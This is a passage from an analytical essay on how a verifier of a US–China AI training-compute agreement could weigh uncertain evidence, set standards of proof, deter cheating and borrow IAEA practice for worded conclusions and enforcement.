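| The saved copy from 10 November took less than 10^25 FLOP to train | 75%, down from 90% | The declared parameters and tokens imply 9 × 10^24 FLOP (ratio near 1, since the developer supplied both) | The cloud bill implies 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP (ratio 3) | Job logs that show the chips' actual utilization | 15 January 2027, when the developer plans to release an update |
| The developer has no hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents | 95.5%, up from 90% | A satellite search found nothing (ratio 0.21) | A gap in chip records (ratio 2) | Serial numbers and current locations of the missing chips | 1 June 2027 |
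| The developer tested the released model for weapons risks, as it promised | 89%, up from 80% | The test report contains a fingerprint that matches the released model (ratio 0.1) | A former employee says the staff tested an earlier copy (ratio 5) | Separate interviews with the testers, and a repeat of one test | 15 January 2027, when the developer plans to release an update |

For the missing chips, the verifier could adapt a proposal from CNAS (2025), an American security think tank. As a condition of importing chips, owners outside the United States would have to prove periodically that the chips weren't in China. A treaty could require owners to prove that each chip was still at its declared site. The ledger should record each chip's last reported location as well as whether it passed the check, so that auditors can tell a missing chip from one that has moved.

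The claims lapse for different reasons. The compute total lapses when training continues, because it applies only to one saved copy of the model. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 100,000 chips could add 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, enough to bring a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the 10^25 threshold. The verifier therefore needs the copy's fingerprint, and a new estimate for the next release.

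Confidence that there is no hidden site declines gradually after a search. If there is a 0.5% chance each month that the developer starts up a new one, the probability of a hidden site rises from 4.5% just after the search to 7.3% six months later. After a year, it is back to about 10%, where it was before the search. The verifier could search again sooner if it learned that the developer was buying unusually large amounts of power equipment.

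The detection rate also becomes outdated as chips become more efficient. According to Scher and Thiergart, performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold per year. At that rate, the capacity of a 10-megawatt site, near the limit of Clymer's trial, could grow from about 10,000 H100-equivalents today to 41,000 in three years and 100,000 in about five. A search that reliably finds a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents now might miss a site with the same capacity by then.

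Methods of hiding things and methods of finding them can improve at different rates. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models a future in which AI steadily makes it easier to build nuclear weapons in secret while detection improves only in steps, so it becomes increasingly uncertain what inspectors can detect. A verifier of AI training would have a similar problem if it measured its detection rates every few years while developers changed their hardware every year.

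### Should verifiers use numbers at all?

The usual complaint is false precision, because a figure such as 4.5% looks like a measurement even when it comes from three guesses. Readers may remember the number and forget the guesses, and an official who already wants to accuse a country can choose a prior that produces the desired result. A ratio can also omit possibilities the analysts never considered. If they didn't think of underwater data centers, for example, careful multiplication won't correct their detection rate.

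A verifier that publishes its detection rates, say 80% for ordinary buildings and 10% for underground sites, shows violators where they are least likely to be caught. If it keeps the rates secret, the accused party can't check the calculation.

These are good reasons to use ranges and to keep some details confidential, but analysts should still use numbers internally. An analyst who writes "unlikely" has made the same guesses without recording them. Numbers also make it possible to check the analysts' record. If they assign a 5% probability to each of 40 claims, about two should turn out to be true. This check works well for questions an inspection can settle, but less well for whether a hidden site exists, because the site could go undetected for decades.

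Verbal scales are the most familiar alternative. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies now attach a range to each phrase. Their 2015 standards define "almost no chance" as 1–5%, "very unlikely" as 5–20%, and "unlikely" as 20–45%. Our single estimate of 4.5% would count as "almost no chance", but the range from 0.6% to 30% spans all three phrases, so a verifier that chose only one would conceal the experts' disagreement.

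Another alternative is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists several explanations, marks which evidence contradicts each one, and tries to reject explanations instead of looking for support for a favorite. Our example might look like this:

| Evidence | One large hidden site | Many small clusters | Chips in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
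| The satellite search finds nothing | Contradicts | Fits | Fits |
| Chip records show a gap | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The government denies hiding chips | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Inspectors find the warehouses empty | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |

This table clearly shows that the gap and the denial don't distinguish between the explanations. It also includes small clusters, which the yes-or-no calculation counted as "no large site". But a search that misses 20% of sites gets the same mark as one that misses 1%, and a careless analyst can still enter the same evidence twice. I'd use the table to decide which hypotheses to consider before estimating any ratios.

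Belief functions are an alternative to probability theory that lets an analyst leave some weight uncommitted. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) applies them to criminal evidence. A verifier could, for instance, assign 5% to a hidden site, 60% to no hidden site, and 35% to "don't know", which would put the probability of a site between 5% and 40%. This distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence, but it's harder to explain to a minister than a simple range.

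Financial auditors mostly reach their overall conclusions without assigning probabilities. International auditing standards require "sufficient appropriate" evidence, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. Auditors generally give more weight to records from independent outsiders than to the company's own, and more to what they observe directly than to what they are told. If two sources conflict, auditors have to investigate further. An AI verifier could adopt these rules immediately, because they don't require detection rates that nobody has measured.

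An auditor following these rules would have caught several of the mistakes above. An auditor who asks where each record came from is less likely to count one announcement three times, and one who asks whether a search could reveal underground sites won't rely on images of rooftops. But applying words such as "sufficient" still requires judgment. War on the Rocks points out that in a treaty, governments make that judgment politically when they decide how much uncertainty to accept.

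## When is the evidence good enough, and what if it is unclear?

A verifier that puts the probability of a violation at 25% still has to decide whether to close the case, keep investigating or accuse somebody. A standard of proof is the level of confidence the verifier requires before acting. Criminal courts require a very high level because convicting an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one, while civil courts often require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

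A verifier needs at least two standards of evidence, one for accepting that a developer complied and another for imposing sanctions. The 90% confidence that Baker and colleagues mention is a standard for accepting compliance. A developer with a 25% chance of having broken the rule doesn't meet it, but hardly anyone would impose sanctions at 25%.

### Missed violations and false accusations

With the same evidence, a verifier can miss fewer violations only by accusing more honest developers. At the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would use 3.2% of the chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose the share of chip-hours left unexplained in honest sites' accounts follows a bell curve, averaging 5% and falling between 3.5% and 6.5% at about two-thirds of these sites. At sites with such an undeclared run, the unexplained share would then average 8.2%, with the same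 spread.

The table shows what would happen at 1,000 such sites if 50 of them had an undeclared run.

| | Strict: alarm at a gap of 6.5% | Lenient: alarm at a gap of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 44 | 28 |
| Violations missed | 6 | 22 |
| Honest sites flagged | 151 | 22 |

The strict threshold catches 16 more violations and flags 129 more honest sites. It's the better choice if a missed violation does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 sites had an undeclared run, a missed violation would have to do about 42 times as much harm.

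Better measurements can reduce both errors. If the verifier halved the spread of the gaps, an alarm set at 6.6% would miss about one violation and flag about 16 honest sites.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the verifier does next. If each alarm only leads to a request for job logs, 151 false alarms are a nuisance, but 22 could destroy the agreement if they lead to sanctions.

### Three inspections or seven

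In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each government chose its number by making a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. Each visit was also an opportunity for espionage.

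Science could help show what each number of visits would achieve. Suppose 70 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and ten were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognized a test, they would have a 37% chance of catching at least one in three visits and a 68% chance in seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But seismology can't determine whether a 37% chance is enough.

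The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

Technical doubts can be genuine and still serve a political purpose. A country can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban could assume the conditions that made this easiest, while supporters could emphasize the difficulty of doing it and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how small an undeclared training run a verifier must be able to detect, and how quickly. Someone who wants an AI agreement to fail can treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

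Daley therefore wants experts to test verification methods before governments commit to positions. They would agree on the threats beforehand, disclose who paid for the tests, have independent teams repeat them, and publish the uncertainty without explaining how to cheat. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators can't wait that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that experts can revise as the technology changes.

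### More assurance, fewer secrets

Daley's main argument is about an agreement much like our rule, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. A monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the developer uses them to confirm the size of a run. The same information could reveal how quickly the country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work.

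The inspected state therefore has a reason to limit access. Limited access leaves the other side less certain, so its politicians demand stronger proof, and obtaining that proof exposes more secrets. Better analysis software can help inspectors find hidden runs, but it can also make this problem worse by extracting more information from harmless-looking data, including data that inspectors collected years earlier.

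How severe the problem is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley draws on this work to contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognize and separate from civilian industry, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data center is somewhere between the two. Outsiders can often see the building, but commercial and military work may run on the same chips.

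The methods proposed for checking secret work, such as a sealed room that releases only a pass or a fail, address part of Daley's argument. They protect large secrets well. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 1.1 trillion bits at two bytes per parameter. Even if every result leaked one bit of the weights, a verifier running 1,000 checks a day would need about 3 million years to collect them all.

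They protect small secrets less well. Nine bits are enough to identify the day of the year a run began, and the timing of the checks might reveal that date anyway. Daley also notes that a long series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A sealed room can't prevent an intelligence service from combining those reports with satellite images, hiring data and publications.

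Daley's remedy is to let the inspected party verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, and to test in advance how much each method leaks. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done for an entire agreement between hostile states. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing, a chip feature designed to let an approved program use secret data without revealing it.

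Assurance conflicts less with secrecy for some claims than for others. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centers much less sensitive than training code or model weights, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. States could probably share chip inventories long before they allowed detailed checks of what the chips were doing. Sharing inventories would help with hidden clusters (2B) sooner than with false declarations (1A).

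### When cheating doesn't pay

A verifier doesn't have to catch every violation if it can make violations unprofitable. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which an opponent is willing to cheat but wants to avoid discovery. Cheating doesn't pay when:

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain

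If a developer gains $100 million from a violation and keeps it even when caught, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion |
| 30% | $333 million |
| 60% | $167 million |
| 90% | $111 million |

In the earlier example with a 30% chance of detection, a $233 million penalty was enough because the developer also lost its gain if caught. The penalty can therefore be smaller when a violation is stopped in time to take away the gain.

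A violator is also more likely to be caught the longer it has to stay hidden. If the chance of discovery is 5% each week, independent of other weeks, a 26-week violation has a 74% chance of being discovered.

Deterrence fails if the prize is large enough. If a government believed that an undeclared run would give it a permanent lead worth $10 trillion, the penalty would have to exceed $11 trillion to deter it, even with a 90% chance of detection. Other countries might be unable to impose that penalty once the violator had its lead. Daley thinks the leading country would then have little reason to accept monitoring at all. An agreement is more plausible when both sides expect any lead to be temporary, so a breakthrough that changes this expectation could undermine the agreement even if the monitoring still works.

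Slow detection causes a similar failure. A developer with a large cluster could finish a prohibited run within days and then copy the model. According to Daley, a system that catches violations only at this point "provides information, not a warning". A large penalty might still deter a company, but nobody can undo what a state has learned or built.

The penalty needed to deter a violation also depends on whether anyone can prove it was deliberate. Suppose the verifier notices 80% of violations, but developers explain away three-quarters of those as equipment faults. The chance of punishment falls to 20%, so the penalty for a violation worth $100 million to the developer must rise from $125 million to $500 million. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as cheating would be just as damaging, because false accusations would soon cause the agreement to collapse.

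Finally, a threat has to be believable. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a state's violation, including sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. Most of these also hurt the countries that impose them, so a violator who expects those countries to back down will discount the penalty.

### How the IAEA words its conclusions

The IAEA has a set of standard conclusions that show how much it was able to verify. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement, gives these figures for 2025:

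| Number of states | What the agency could verify | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Declared material, and the absence of undeclared material and activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 63 | Declared material; its evaluation of undeclared material was still under way | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 32 | Declared material; these states had no additional protocol in force | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
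| 11 | Too little, because of an outdated agreement | None |

An additional protocol gives the agency more information and access to more places. Other categories include the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for which the agency draws conclusions only about material at selected facilities. An EU statement (2026) confirms the figures of 75 and 63.

The IAEA's conclusion about all of a state's nuclear material is called the broader conclusion. Bytchkov and Cooley explain in *IAEA Safeguards System* that to draw this conclusion, the agency must have "sufficiently high confidence" that the state's declarations are correct and complete. It must also have done enough inspections, evaluated all the relevant information it has, and followed up every anomaly. The agency doesn't publish a probability.

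Gaining this confidence can take years. Seventy-four states had a broader conclusion for 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), and 75 had one for 2024, according to the IAEA.

A state without a broader conclusion isn't necessarily under suspicion. The EU notes that the agency couldn't draw one for Ukraine because conditions outside the country's control made some material impossible to verify. The agency found nothing there that would raise a proliferation concern.

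A conclusion about declared material can also mislead readers who overlook the word "declared". In 2022, the IAEA found no sign that Syria had diverted declared material at the places it inspected. But the agency had earlier judged that a building Israel destroyed in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor, and Syria still hadn't answered the agency's questions.

Sometimes the agency can't reach even the narrower conclusion. The IAEA (2026) reports that it warned Iran in a January 2026 letter that without declarations and access, it couldn't conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Fakti.bg's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran* quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that there was no evidence that Iran was building a bomb, but that the agency couldn't confirm that the program was entirely peaceful. The case was still unresolved in November. Associated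 Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss monitoring while it was under threat of military attack.

An AI verifier could use similar wording. After checking 1A and 1B, it could conclude that a developer's declared runs complied with the rule. If it had also checked 2A, it could add that it found no large undeclared run on the known clusters. It should not say that all the developer's large runs complied unless it has also checked 2B. If the developer blocked a necessary check, the verifier should report that it could not reach a conclusion.

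Bytchkov and Cooley complain that the IAEA's reports give member states too little detail to judge whether its inspections were effective and its conclusions technically sound. An AI verifier should avoid this weakness, and could do so by publishing the size of violation it could detect and a range for its detection rate, while keeping the details of its methods confidential.

### What to do about an unclear finding

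Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly severe responses when the evidence is ambiguous.

| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The verifier asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides | A dishonest developer gains time |
| Focused investigation | The verifier inspects more chips, samples more jobs or interviews more people at the suspicious site | Too expensive for routine use |
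| More intrusive checks | Tests release more information, and people may read the developer's code | Exposes secrets |
| Temporary shutdown | Some or all of the developer's clusters stop while the investigation continues | Costly if the developer is honest, and doesn't stop a hidden cluster |
| Partial penalty | The enforcers impose part of the penalty, or the full penalty with some probability | Punishes some honest developers |

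In the ledger of claims, a cloud bill raised the estimated probability that a developer had exceeded 10^25 FLOP to 25%. The verifier should first ask for the job logs and set a deadline of a few days, so that the developer can't use the delay to finish another run.

If the logs don't explain the discrepancy, the verifier can rerun a larger sample of the declared work. The IAEA does something similar when it remeasures a facility's entire stock of nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues point out that the prospect of such an investigation gives honest operators a reason to keep good records.

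More intrusive checks give more assurance but reveal more of the developer's secrets. A test that normally releases only a pass or a fail might instead release a few kilobytes of data, enough to reveal part of an algorithm. The two sides could then let people examine the declaration, starting with the developer's employees who know the work. If the verifier's own inspectors read the code, the developer loses much of the confidentiality it was promised. The agreement should specify which findings justify this step, because neither side will want to negotiate it during a dispute.

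A shutdown requires stronger evidence. Stopping 100,000 chips for two weeks costs about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour. If a missed violation would do $100 million of harm and the shutdown would prevent all of it, the risk of stopping an honest developer is worth taking only when the chance of a violation exceeds 40%. At 25%, the verifier should keep investigating. If the violation would do $300 million of harm, the threshold falls to 18%, so a 25% chance would justify a shutdown.

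Partial penalties are meant for a developer that commits several small violations and has an excuse for each. If nobody acts unless a violation is at least 50% likely, the developer can keep committing violations that each appear only 25% likely. If the full penalty is $400 million, fining the developer a quarter of that, $100 million, each time would remove that opportunity. But an honest developer with poor records would pay the same, and a court might reject a fine for a violation that probably didn't happen. More frequent inspections, at the developer's expense, would be easier to defend.

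Cankaya wants both sides to test the equipment for common faults beforehand and agree on an investigation procedure that always attributes the problem to either error or malice. That is a good aim, but the IAEA's experience with Iran and Syria shows that a case can remain open for years. An agreement therefore also needs a default for unresolved cases, such as withholding a conclusion and continuing the additional checks.

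### Who should decide?

Technical experts should establish what happened and how certain they are. How much risk to accept is a political choice, so governments should set the standards of proof, preferably before anyone knows which country will face the first accusation. Daley's proposed agreement divides the work this way. A jointly run technical body would compare records and request access, while the parties would decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

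The IAEA separates assessing evidence from judging compliance. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its Board of Governors, which represents member states, asked the director general to assess possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. After receiving the assessment, the Board voted in June 2025 that Iran wasn't complying with its obligations.

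One reason for this separation is that inspectors who also decide on sanctions may soften a finding because they fear the consequences, or exaggerate one to justify a punishment they favor. A state is also more likely to admit inspectors who can't punish it themselves. Finally, a single body that can both search data centers and shut them down has a great deal of power, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

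The European Commission does both jobs, but developers can challenge its fines in the EU's Court of Justice. No comparable court could compel the United States or China to accept a penalty.

A drawback of separating verification from enforcement is that the enforcers may ignore a sound finding. If an AI verifier referred cases to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA can, the United States and China could each veto any resolution to punish them. An agreement between them would need consequences that don't depend on such a vote. For example, a confirmed breach could automatically trigger additional inspections, and then let the other side suspend trade benefits. As a last resort, the other side could stop complying too, although that would bring back the race the agreement was meant to restrain.
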